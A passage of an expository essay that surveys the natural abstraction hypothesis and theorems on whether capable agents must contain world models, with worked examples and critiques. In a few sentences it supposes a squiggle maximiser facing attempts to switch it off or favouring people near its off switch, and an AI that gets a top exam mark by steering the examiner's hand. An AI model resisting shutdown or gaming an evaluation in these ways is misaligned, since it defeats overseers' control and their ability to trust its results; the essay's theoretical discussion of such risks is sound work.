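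Uncertainty about the goal makes the agent keep more information, and unlimited uncertainty makes it keep everything. The variety of the possible goals matters more than their number. If each row of the board must be a single colour, there are 64 possible patterns, but the agent needs only six labels, one for each row. Yet a set of six patterns can require all 36 labels if the patterns divide the board in different enough ways. For example, suppose the squares are numbered from 0 to 35 in six-digit binary. The first pattern colours a square black if its first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. Any two squares differ in at least one digit, so at least one pattern gives them different colours, and they can't share a label.

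| Possible goals | Labels needed | Average information in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Goal A only | 2 | 1.00 bits |
| Goal A or goal B | 4 | 1.99 bits |
| 64 patterns with rows of a single colour | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 6 patterns based on binary digits | 36 | 5.17 bits |
| All 2³⁶ patterns | 36 | 5.17 bits |

An agent with too little room for a complete record would have to group some of the squares. But if all 2³⁶ patterns are equally likely, it has no reason to prefer one grouping to another. With two groups of 18 squares, it would name a square's colour correctly about 59% of the time, whether the groups were the top and bottom halves or were chosen at random. The agent has a reason to group squares by row only if the patterns tend to follow rows.

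The theorem alone therefore doesn't yield any abstractions. It allows the agent to discard early data that have no bearing on the system, but in this example every difference between positions matters to some goal. The box of gas is a more favourable case because the gas is chaotic, which makes almost all of the early detail useless for later predictions, whatever the agent's goal. Wentworth's argument requires that detail become useless in this way across much of the world, including the parts that agents have to deal with.

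The theorem also allows no mistakes, so the agent must prepare for goal B even if goal B is very unlikely. Suppose goal A has a 90% chance of coming up. With only the labels "top" and "bottom", the agent would always be right under goal A. Under goal B, it would do best to answer "white" every time, which is right for the 20 rim squares. Overall, it would be right about 95.6% of the time, or about 99.6% if goal A had a 99% chance. An agent with limited storage might reasonably accept that error rate and never learn what the rim is. Real agents can tolerate some mistakes and have limited memories, so they have reason to prepare for tasks that are likely or important, and only weak reasons to prepare for the rest.

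### Which goals create the incentive

A thermostat gains nothing from preparing for other tasks, because its task never changes. A commenter under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that thermostats really do regulate without modelling or learning anything, and asked for a practical example that the theorem does cover. Harwood replied that it is a toy model and that he probably couldn't give an example that would satisfy all the commenter's objections. He was interested in the theory of agents rather than in improving thermostats. Conant and Ashby called devices that wait for an error and then correct it "primitive and demonstrably inferior".

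A short task with a known goal doesn't create the incentive either. Naming the square's colour under goal A takes one bit of memory, and more intelligence wouldn't improve on that.

Variety and difficulty are not enough by themselves. A chess program faces an enormous number of positions and needs a great deal of skill, but nearly all the information it needs about the position is on the board when it has to move. It has a strong incentive to understand pawn structures, but because it never faces a task outside chess, it has none to understand human relationships.

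The incentive is strong when a goal takes a long time to achieve, when the agent can't foresee the steps, and when information is hard to recover later. Many goals that are simple to state meet these conditions if the agent has to guarantee success. For example, an agent that had to keep one room at 20°C for a century would need to deal with power cuts, worn-out parts, floods and new owners who wanted the room colder.

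Wentworth did not estimate what share of goals create the incentive, and it is unclear how anyone could, because there are infinitely many possible goals and the share depends on how one weights them. If a goal with a one-second deadline counts as much as a goal with a one-century deadline, trivial goals might make up most of the total. For AI safety, it is more useful to ask which goals developers are likely to give their systems or produce in them by accident.

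A general-purpose assistant, for example, gets its proximate goals late because developers train it before its users have decided what to ask. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* applied the theorem to neural networks and concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, store and use internal models of their environments. Here, the training data are the early data, the network's trained parameters are the note, and a user's request is the later data.

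The comparison supports the commenter's conclusion only loosely. Trained networks don't make the best possible decisions, and nothing forces them to store only the minimum. Their training tasks, however varied, don't depend on every difference between possible states of the world. Training favors keeping whatever helped with those tasks, and the network may lack something that a user later needs for the first time.

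## What success at many goals requires an agent to know

The second step in Wentworth's argument is that an agent ready for many tasks already holds many abstractions. The Gooder Regulator theorem supports this only for agents that decide perfectly and waste no storage. Since 2024, several researchers have proved theorems that start from how often an agent succeeds at a range of tasks, which is easier to measure.

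Their conclusions concern world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, because people use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Most of the theorems below use a narrow meaning, in which an agent has a world model if someone could use its behaviour to work out, at least roughly, how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

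### Success at one goal

Success at a single goal implies very little knowledge, since the theorem by Virgo and colleagues lets an observer attribute a belief even to a doorstop.

Suppose a heater has to keep a greenhouse between 15°C and 21°C. The temperature rises one degree a minute while the heater is on and falls at the same rate while it is off. The heater switches off when its sensor reads 20°C and on when it reads 16°C.

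To find the heater's "beliefs", an observer lists combinations of heater setting and temperature, chosen so that once the system is in one of them, it never leaves the list. The list pairs "on" with 16°C to 19°C and "off" with 17°C to 20°C. The observer then treats each setting as a belief that the temperature is in the range paired with it, so a heater that is on "believes" that the greenhouse is between 16°C and 19°C.

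These beliefs have to change in a way that fits the incoming information, but Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget any of it. If the heater is on and the sensor reads 18°C, a careful reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 18°C. The heater only stays on, which represents the belief that the temperature is somewhere from 16°C to 19°C. It still passes the test, because it is allowed to forget the exact reading.

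Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs an observer attributed to the detective would reflect real knowledge of the case. But their theorem doesn't distinguish the detective from the heater, so anyone who claims that successful agents know a lot has to assume more than success at one goal.

### Success at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assumed instead that the agent succeeds at many goals. Its world has a finite number of states, and it has at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.

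The simplest goals are to reach a given state immediately, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. If the repair takes six steps and alerting the engineer counts as one, the goal has a depth of six.

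Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible agent. A failure rate of δ means that, for every goal up to a given depth,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible robot would succeed half the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 succeeds at least 40% of the time. The failure rate, also called regret, doesn't penalise an agent for goals that no agent could achieve.

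They proved that the choices of any such agent reveal the probabilities that govern its world, with an error that shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals. The proof describes how to extract those probabilities.

Suppose the maintenance robot works near a stiff door that closes by itself, and a push opens the door 30% of the time. A researcher asks the robot to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if at most k pushes open the door. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if more than k do. The robot can't influence how many pushes work, so it can affect its chance of success only by choosing which button to press.

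| k | Chance of success after the left button | Chance of success after the right button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% |

The best possible robot presses the right button when k is 0, 1 or 2 and the left button when k is 3 or more. The researcher divides 2.5, the point halfway between 2 and 3, by the ten pushes to get an estimate of 0.25. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch to the left button at k = 30, and the estimate would be 0.295. The researcher can make these estimates without watching the door, just by seeing which button the robot presses.

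A less capable robot might switch at a different point. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could start pressing the left button when k is 2, because 38.3% is more than six tenths of 61.7%. It couldn't start earlier, and it would have to start by the time k is 3, so the researcher's estimate would be either 0.15 or 0.25.

By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the researcher can build a complete model of the robot's world.

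### How accurate the model must be

If the true probability of an outcome is P, and the agent has a failure rate of δ for goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives some values of this limit.

| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
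| 0.5 | 0 | 5,001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But to achieve even that rate on goals hundreds of steps deep, it needs a fairly accurate model.

In the last row, an error of 0.02 is twice the probability itself, so the agent could act as if something that happens once in a hundred tries never happened. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited success or limited depth need to learn only the more common transitions. This weakens the support for Wentworth's claim, because a rare event can still matter a great deal. For example, a squiggle maximiser might face only one attempt to switch it off.

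The proof doesn't need the agent to succeed at every goal. For each transition it uses only n goals, like those with the two buttons. But together the goals have to test every transition in the world, much as six well-chosen patterns were enough to make an agent remember all 36 squares of Harwood's board. For example, a robot that can do anything involving doors, but nothing else, needs to know only about doors.

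An agent that passes all these tests has enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal about the same states. Richens and colleagues suggest this might explain how systems trained on some tasks do well at others. That information would also provide much of the readiness Wentworth's argument requires.

However, like Harwood's result about regulators, the theorem concerns behaviour, not internal structure. A researcher could reconstruct the probabilities even from a robot that looked up the right button for each goal in an enormous table, though the robot itself might not be able to. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

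### Agents that look one step ahead

The goals also have to involve more than one step. Suppose the robot's goal is always to have the door open at the next step, and it can push or pull. It needs to know which works better, but not how well either works. If pushing is better, the robot should push whether that opens the door 30% or 90% of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that when each goal ends after one step, an optimal agent's choices place no limits on the probabilities in its world. Any choices would be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever those effects were. In a more ordinary world, the agent's choices would at least reveal which action works better. But such comparisons are far less than a world model, so a system can do well at many different one-step goals and know little.

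### A test on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on a random sequence of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then recovered a model of the world from each agent's choices between goals. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
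|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Making the goals deeper eventually stopped helping, probably because the agents' knowledge was limited. The world has 100 combinations of state and action, so even 10,000 steps give an agent only about 100 tries at each.

The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, which suggests that an agent doesn't need to be competent at every goal for its choices to reveal a good model.

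But Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so their experiment shows that one can recover an agent's model from its choices if it has a model. It doesn't show that an agent designed without a model would acquire one, which is the more surprising part of the theorem. For that part, they rely on the proof and on other researchers' evidence that some agents designed without a model form implicit ones.

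### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

The 2025 theorem does not cover agents that sometimes choose at random or agents that see only part of their world. Two papers from 2026 cover both cases.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that an agent that randomizes its choices must still know its world if its failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because a robot that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best possible robot, and its choices would reveal nothing.

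Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. "At most three successes in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of successes and failures, and "more than three" covers the other 848. Cifuentes instead used goals with only two alternatives, such as one successful push or several failed pushes in a row. When a push works 30% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is 34.3%, and of four, 24.0%. The best possible robot would therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. From these two choices alone, a researcher could work out that a push works between about 28% and 32% of the time.

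*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average. In each test, the agent bets on whether a series of actions will produce a particular observation. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible win rate that it loses. If the chance of the observation is 90%, an agent that bets against it wins 10% of the time instead of 90%, a regret of about 0.89. If the chance is 51%, betting against it gives a regret of only about 0.04. An agent with low average regret must therefore predict the clear cases correctly, but not necessarily the close ones.

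The same reasoning shows what the agent has to remember. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent that remembers both histories identically has to bet the same way after each, so it wins half its bets on average when it could have won 90%. Its regret is about 0.44. The evening doctor who writes one note for two different patients has the same problem, but Nayebi calculated the regret this causes, without assuming that the agent is perfect.

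Cifuentes and Nayebi reach different conclusions about agents with limited senses because they state the goals differently. Cifuentes's goals refer to the true state of the world, even if the agent can't see it, and Cifuentes proved that the agent's choices still reveal how the underlying states change. Nayebi's goals are bets about what the agent will observe, and Nayebi wrote that, without further assumptions, low regret doesn't guarantee that the agent's choices reveal those changes.

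Cifuentes discusses an extreme case in which every state looks the same to the agent. The agent must still know the probabilities to choose between two goals about the true states, but once it has chosen, it can do no better than move at random. It may even achieve its goal without being able to tell. It is hard to see how it could have learned the probabilities from its own experience. If its goals referred only to its observations, it wouldn't need to know anything about the true states, so what an agent must know depends on how its goals are stated.

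### One goal in changing surroundings

An agent with a fixed goal may still need a rich model, because its environment might change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered such an agent, which has to keep making good decisions after someone changes its environment and tells it what changed.

Suppose a shopkeeper checks a thermometer each morning to decide how much ice cream to order. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer, the reading rises but demand doesn't. A shopkeeper who knew only that high readings go with high sales would order too much. To cope with every such change, the shopkeeper must know that the weather affects the thermometer and not the other way round.

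Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all cases, an agent that makes the best decision after any such change must have learned the causes of everything that influences how well it does. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its causal model may be slightly wrong, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also recovered causal models from simulated decisions in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables. Their proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, like the shopkeeper's order, which doesn't affect the weather.

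The goal still determines which part of the world the agent has to understand. The shopkeeper must know about anything that affects the profit on ice cream and can ignore the rest. But Richens and Everitt also proved that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions for any other goal about the same variables, so a rival who wanted to ruin the shop could use everything the shopkeeper had learned.

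This fits the squiggle maximiser, with its single final goal, better than the theorems about many goals do.

### Models built for one goal

When engineers deliberately build a model for one goal, they can leave out a lot. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should model only what helps it plan. When such an agent evaluates an action, it usually adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that might follow:

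r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

Here, r is the reward for taking action a in state s, p is the probability of each next state s′, v is the value of that state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Averaging this calculation over the actions a policy might choose gives a Bellman update. Grimm and colleagues called a model "value equivalent" if it gives the same updates as the real environment for chosen sets of policies and value functions.

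Suppose a ferry leaving in bad weather reaches the north harbour 50% of the time, reaches the south harbour 30% of the time, and turns back the other 20% of the time. A company that earns £10 for reaching either harbour expects to earn £8. A model in which the ferry reaches the north harbour 80% of the time and never reaches the south harbour is wrong, but it is adequate for the company because it also gives expected earnings of £8.

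A second company earns £10 only if the ferry reaches the south harbour, so it expects to earn £3. A model that works for both companies must give the south harbour a probability of 30% and the two harbours a total of 80%. Only the true probabilities meet both conditions.

Each extra policy or value function adds a condition that the model has to meet, so it can only rule models out. In this example, two value functions were enough for three outcomes. In general, an action with N possible outcomes requires N − 1 value functions that differ enough from one another. A third company that earned £20 for reaching either harbour would rule out no more models, because its value function is twice the first company's.

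*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that a value-equivalent model, like a state abstraction, can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task. But the model has less room for error as the agent has to serve more goals that depend on different things, which is the counterpart of the theorems about general agents.

A single goal can also impose many conditions, because each plan for reaching it may give the states different values. An agent that has to compare many unfamiliar plans therefore needs a better model than one that only follows its usual plan.

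### What trained systems learn

MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, gives some evidence from practice. It learns a game without being given the rules, and searches for good moves inside a model it has learned. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its developers train this model to predict the rewards, values and improved policies that the search needs, rather than to reproduce what the system observes.

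Jinke He and colleagues tested MuZero's learned model in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They found that the model was poor at evaluating policies it hadn't been trained on, which limits how much MuZero can improve its play by planning. MuZero still plays well because its search favours moves that its existing policy already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

This is roughly what value equivalence would predict for a system that needs to be right only about the plans it normally considers. The result concerns new policies rather than new goals, but a new goal would usually require an unfamiliar policy, so the model would probably do badly there too. Poor generalisation might also come from a lack of varied experience rather than from having a single goal. A cleaner test would give otherwise identical systems the same experience, train some on one goal and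 others on many, and compare their models.

Training on many tasks might also affect how a network arranges its knowledge. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) links training on several tasks to disentangled representations, which separate the factors that vary independently in the data, such as a ship's latitude and longitude. A geometrical example shows why the number of tasks should matter.

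Suppose a network receives noisy signals from a ship and has to give the probability that the ship is north of a certain line on the map. Anyone who knows the amount of noise can use this probability to calculate how far the ship is from the line, but not where it is along the line. They could calculate the ship's position if they also had the answer to a second task, with a line that crosses the first. A third line would add nothing new. Similarly, a problem with ten hidden factors would need ten tasks, each testing a different combination of factors.

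The calculation shows only that the position can be recovered from the answers. The network could still mix latitude and longitude in its internal representation, or store the two distances without representing latitude at all.

### Models without new concepts

Richens and colleagues take the list of possible states as given and define the agent's goals in terms of those states. For the stiff door, the list might contain "open" and "closed". Their theorem then implies that a capable robot must know how often a push opens the door. It doesn't imply that the robot will ever form the concept of damp, even if the door sticks because damp has swollen the wood.

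If the door sticks more after rain, the probability of opening it is no longer fixed, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. A researcher could satisfy the assumption by adding "damp" to the list of states, but then the researcher would have supplied the concept.

Nayebi's theorem comes closer to showing that an agent must find a concept for itself. The agent in the theorem has only a history of observations, and nobody tells it which parts matter. If pushing the door nearly always works after dry weather and nearly always fails after rain, an agent with low regret has to remember the two kinds of history differently, so it draws a distinction that nobody gave it.

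Nayebi also proved that two agents will group their histories in the same way, apart from the labels they use, if both score nearly perfectly on the same tests and neither stores unnecessary distinctions. Both robots would then have something equivalent to "after rain". Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the convergence Wentworth predicts, but it requires the agents to face the same tests. A robot that only ever opened metal windows wouldn't need the distinction. The theorem also assumes the agents already do well, so it doesn't explain how either robot learned to notice the rain.

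A complete model of Harwood's board needs only a few rules. For example, flipping a square changes its colour, and moving the cursor changes only the cursor's position. Players A and B could both know these rules perfectly and still have no use for each other's categories.

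## Why the concepts it forms would be the natural ones

Wentworth described an imaginary AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic components of particles and forces in modern physics. People exist in its model, because a complete simulation of the fields includes everyone's body and brain, but the AI doesn't use the concept of a person in its reasoning.

Suppose this AI takes an oral exam in history. It can get the highest mark without knowing what a war is. It simulates what the examiner's body would do after each sound its loudspeaker could make, then makes the sound that leads the examiner's hand to write the highest mark. An agent like this could achieve many different goals, so it would have an excellent world model. But anyone who wanted to give it a human goal would have to specify that goal in terms of quantum fields.

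Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such a thing, but the example shows that an agent can know a lot without using natural abstractions. His argument therefore needs a further premise about why real agents would use them.

### Cheap and correct reasoning

In the comments under *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth told Harwood that an agent can always reason correctly at the lowest level, but this takes a lot of computation. An abstraction that doesn't fit the world takes less, but leads to wrong predictions and poor decisions. He claimed that reasoning correctly with little computation requires natural abstractions.

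Modeling a system at the lowest level can take enormous resources. An exact description of 300 quantum particles, each with only two possible states, generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wentworth added that an agent might instead need an exponentially large amount of training. He therefore expected almost all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions in practice, though a given system might use only some of them and be wrong about some things.

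Whether a concept is correct depends on how much error an agent can accept. A carpenter can treat a steel beam as rigid, but an engineer who has to position a telescope mirror to within a thousandth of a millimetre can't. In another discussion of Wentworth's views, a commenter argued that human concepts come with a certain amount of prediction error, and that an AI that wanted much less would need very different concepts. If so, capable AIs might converge on concepts that differ from people's.

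How efficient a category is also depends on the task. On Harwood's board, the categories that are efficient and correct for one player are useless to the other. The premise therefore holds only if regularities in the world make the same summaries efficient for many different tasks.

Even then, efficient and correct behaviour doesn't guarantee natural concepts inside the agent. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth pointed out that an optimal system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, so anyone who looked in the middle would see only noise. Encryption takes fairly little computation, so the efficiency argument hardly rules this out.

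Wentworth expected other pressures to favour natural abstractions too. Training might favour strategies that still work when the data change a little, or networks that still work when their parameters change a little. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned a possibly related finding that networks take longer to memorise random labels for images made of random pixels than to learn to classify real images.

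### Natural latents

To test the premise, we need a definition of a natural abstraction that doesn't mention what agents do. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) provides one. A latent variable is something not directly observed that a model uses to explain observations, as a doctor uses "infection" to explain both a fever and a cough. A latent variable Λ is natural over two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

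Mediation means that, for anyone who knows the latent, neither set of observations gives any further information about the other:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

Redundancy means that either set of observations is enough to work out the latent:

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Here, H(Λ | X₁) is the entropy that remains in the latent for someone who knows X₁.

Suppose a bag contains two coins that look the same. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches. The latent variable is which coin they picked.

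Mediation holds exactly, because someone who knows which coin it is learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches:

| Flips in each batch | Average uncertainty about the coin after one batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 bits |
| 3 | 0.138 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits |
| 10 | 0.003 bits |

Which coin was flipped is very nearly a natural latent when each batch has ten flips, but not when each has only one. With single flips, the two results still match 82% of the time, so there is a real regularity, but no latent satisfies both conditions exactly.

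The conditions rule out concepts that contain too much or too little. A concept that includes both which coin it is and how the first flip landed mediates between the batches, but you can't tell from the second batch how that flip landed. A latent that never varies is trivially redundant, but it contains too little to explain why the batches resemble each other.

Temperature is the standard physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any two well-separated regions have the same temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by studying those in the other.

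### Translation between agents

Wentworth and Lorell used this definition to ask when one agent can be sure that its concept corresponds to something in another agent's model. Their agents are called Alice and Bob, and the theorem makes three assumptions about them:

- They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latents fully explain the relationship between X₁ and X₂, so both satisfy mediation.

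Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Alice's latent is natural and the value of Bob's is fixed. X₁ and X₂ are then independent. Alice's latent can be calculated from either of them, and the two results always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

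Alice's latent must satisfy the redundancy condition to be guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. Suppose Bob memorises the first batch of flips and uses the whole record as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because the first batch can't tell him anything about the second that he hasn't already taken into account. Alice's latent can then be a function of Bob's only if it can be worked out from the first batch alone. Bob could equally have memorised the second batch, so Alice's latent must also be computable from that batch alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

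The theorem also covers approximate cases. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. She notes which side comes up more often in 1,000 flips, then flips the coin another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

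These assumptions don't include a utility function. A casino inspector and a cheat could want opposite things from the coin, but if both predict its flips and explain how the batches are related, each has a latent that determines which coin it is. This supports Wentworth's answer to Soto, but only for agents that model how the batches are related. An agent whose goal gives it no reason to predict the flips might not satisfy the assumptions.

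The guarantee is also limited, because one quantity can determine another even if no one could ever calculate the second from the first. The AI that simulates quantum fields satisfies the mediation assumption, because its full description of the world would leave nothing unexplained. Its model therefore determines every natural latent over the observations it predicts, although the AI uses none of those latents. The same is true of an AI that encrypts its observations.

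So the theorem doesn't show that agents will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell say only that we should "intuitively" expect many systems to do so, and give two reasons. A natural latent contains less information than any other latent that explains the relationship, so it suits a system that can pass only limited information between its parts. It also contains everything that both sets of observations reveal independently, so it suits a system that needs to keep working when one of its inputs fails. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which abramdemski explains for a wider audience in *Condensation*, is also an attempt to specify which latent variables a model should contain.

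### A discrete set of abstractions

Wentworth also claims that the natural abstractions in any environment form a discrete set. If two people both have an intuitive concept of snow, he doesn't expect their concepts to differ by an arbitrarily small amount, though they may define the word slightly differently. A skier may also distinguish powder from slush, but Wentworth expects those finer concepts to be discrete too.

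A commenter under *Abstractions are not Natural* argued that the natural abstraction is distance, and that the metre is just a convention. Different cultures have measured length in metres, yards and cubits, and there is a continuous range of possible units.

If the set of natural concepts is discrete, an AI's goal can affect whether it uses the concept "human" but can't shift that concept slightly. If there were instead a continuous range of concepts close to "human", a squiggle maximiser might settle on one that gave extra weight to people who could reach its off switch and hardly counted babies. Researchers who pointed the AI's search at this concept would get a slightly wrong target, which Wentworth thinks could be disastrous.

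Wentworth told Harwood that narrow or weak agents will use more similar subsets of the natural abstractions if they have similar senses and goals. A fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of them, sometimes by learning them at run time. His account of natural abstractions therefore includes learning at run time, and researchers can test the account even on weak agents. These should use concepts from a common set rather than concepts that vary smoothly from one agent to the next.

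His main evidence for discreteness comes from language. In the AXRP interview, he said that babies can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures made of 100 black or white dots, and a word could in principle apply to any set of them. A child who considered every set equally likely would have to ask about every picture to learn the word. But a child choosing between 1,000 distinct meanings could in principle find the right one with ten yes-or-no questions.

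This is good evidence that children have candidate meanings in mind before they hear a word. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would have the same candidates, because children and their parents have similar brains as well as the same environment.

The 2025 theorem partly supports this. If two latents are both natural over the same observations, each determines the other, so they are the same concept in different notation. But an agent's goal may affect which observations it attends to, and the approximate version of the theorem allows small differences between the latents.

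Nate Soares, who had worked on a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the set of natural abstractions would be small enough to be much help. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions. The ones a mind noticed would then depend heavily on its design, training and objectives. If he is right, an agent's goals could strongly influence which natural abstractions it knows, even if such abstractions exist.

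### Choosing how to divide the world

Soto (2024) objected in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* that pressure is useful only for some ways of grouping the states of a gas. He took this further in *Why does generalization work?*, arguing that for any grouping, one can find others that share information with it.

The coin-toss labels from the block of flats show how easy this is. Someone who cared about "blue" flats could find the category "flats that are blue or have a tenant called Ann" useful, because it contains information about which flats are blue. One could invent endless categories like this. Soto also noted that someone could scramble a description of the universe, for example by shuffling positions in space, until nobody could find molecules in it.

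*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a review of Wentworth's research by Chan, Lang and Jenner, criticizes his definitions for depending on which variables one starts with, since the same physical system can be described in many ways.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world. Things directly affect only what is near them, so it makes sense to start with small patches of space and time. A variable that mixed the states of five distant patches would make no sense, and an evolving creature's senses wouldn't usually mix them either. One reviewer objected that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which are variables that combine information from different places.

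Some kinds of scrambling also leave the world's structure intact. Suppose someone randomly swaps the wires between a camera's sensor and an AI, so that every picture looks like noise. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so after enough pictures the AI could learn which wires' signals tend to vary together and use that to reconstruct the layout. Strong encryption would leave no such clues. But a commenter on Soto's post pointed out that a table for translating between an arbitrary sequence of states and an observer might be too large to fit in the universe.

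Soto's logical point still holds despite these replies, since physics doesn't forbid an agent from caring about blue flats. But the replies suggest that the strangest groupings take too many resources to use, and that most of the less demanding ones would help almost nobody. Soto himself considered defining a natural abstraction as a good summary for most observers and goals. This definition would require a way to weight the possible observers, and the average would mean little if they differed a lot.

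### Gaps in the theory

Before 2025, Wentworth's theorems had more basic problems. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorems applied only to infinite systems, didn't describe how an agent would encode its abstractions and didn't support several of Wentworth's main claims. They were also concerned that nobody had run a major experiment nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said he had overstated one claim, and that he had run small experiments on image-recognition networks but wanted to find the right theory before trying to produce convincing evidence.

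One of Wentworth's ideas was that the concept "window" consists of whatever someone could work out about one window by looking at others, such as its likely height and tint. Soares found this interesting but possibly circular, because someone must already know which objects are windows to know which ones to look at. He also saw a problem with the theorem behind it, which required infinitely many variables, while the world contains only finitely many windows.

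Soares also objected to a theorem about systems that have small summaries. The theorem assumed that the summaries existed and described the consequences, but he wanted to know why they should exist at all. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap.

The 2025 theorem doesn't depend on infinity. It works for as few as two sets of observations and gives an explicit limit on the error. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two sets share some feature that anyone could read from either, and are otherwise unrelated. Many ordinary regularities probably don't have this form. For example, tall parents tend to have tall children, but no feature of the parents' height can be read with certainty from a child's. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide the observations, and it doesn't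 determine how either would encode the latent.

### Choices in physics

In 2026, another critic challenged Wentworth's most favourable example, the box of gas. Physicists define one common kind of entropy by counting the microscopic arrangements that fit a large-scale description. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, physicists divide the range of possibilities into cells and count the cells. No law of classical physics determines how large the cells should be.

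The critic concluded that physicists can't derive large-scale concepts from the microscopic physics alone, because an observer has to make choices first. The choice of cells even affects whether entropy increases, since an entropy calculated from the exact microscopic probabilities stays constant. The critic added that temperature has no single microscopic basis. A gas of molecules and a gas of light can have the same temperature, although their constituents are completely different.

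Some of these choices matter less than they appear to. For a fixed amount of gas, halving the size of every cell adds the same amount to the entropy of every state, so the differences in entropy between states don't change. Wentworth's argument about the gas relies on chaos, so it doesn't depend on entropy increasing. For temperature to be a natural latent, separate parts of a system must share a temperature and be otherwise independent. This is possible for both molecules and light, so temperature doesn't need to have the same microscopic basis everywhere.

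The critic accepted the mathematics of natural latents but objected to the claim that the world's important features generally have this form. That objection is harder to answer, because Wentworth's theorems don't imply that "window" or "tenant" is a natural latent like temperature, and most of the world is much less uniform than a gas at equilibrium.

The critic also argued that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, with no smooth transitions between them. If so, there may be no single best set of concepts for everything. But Wentworth's claim about learning could still be true, because an agent might learn the concepts for each scale when it needed them. Many physicists use one set for liquids and another for atoms.

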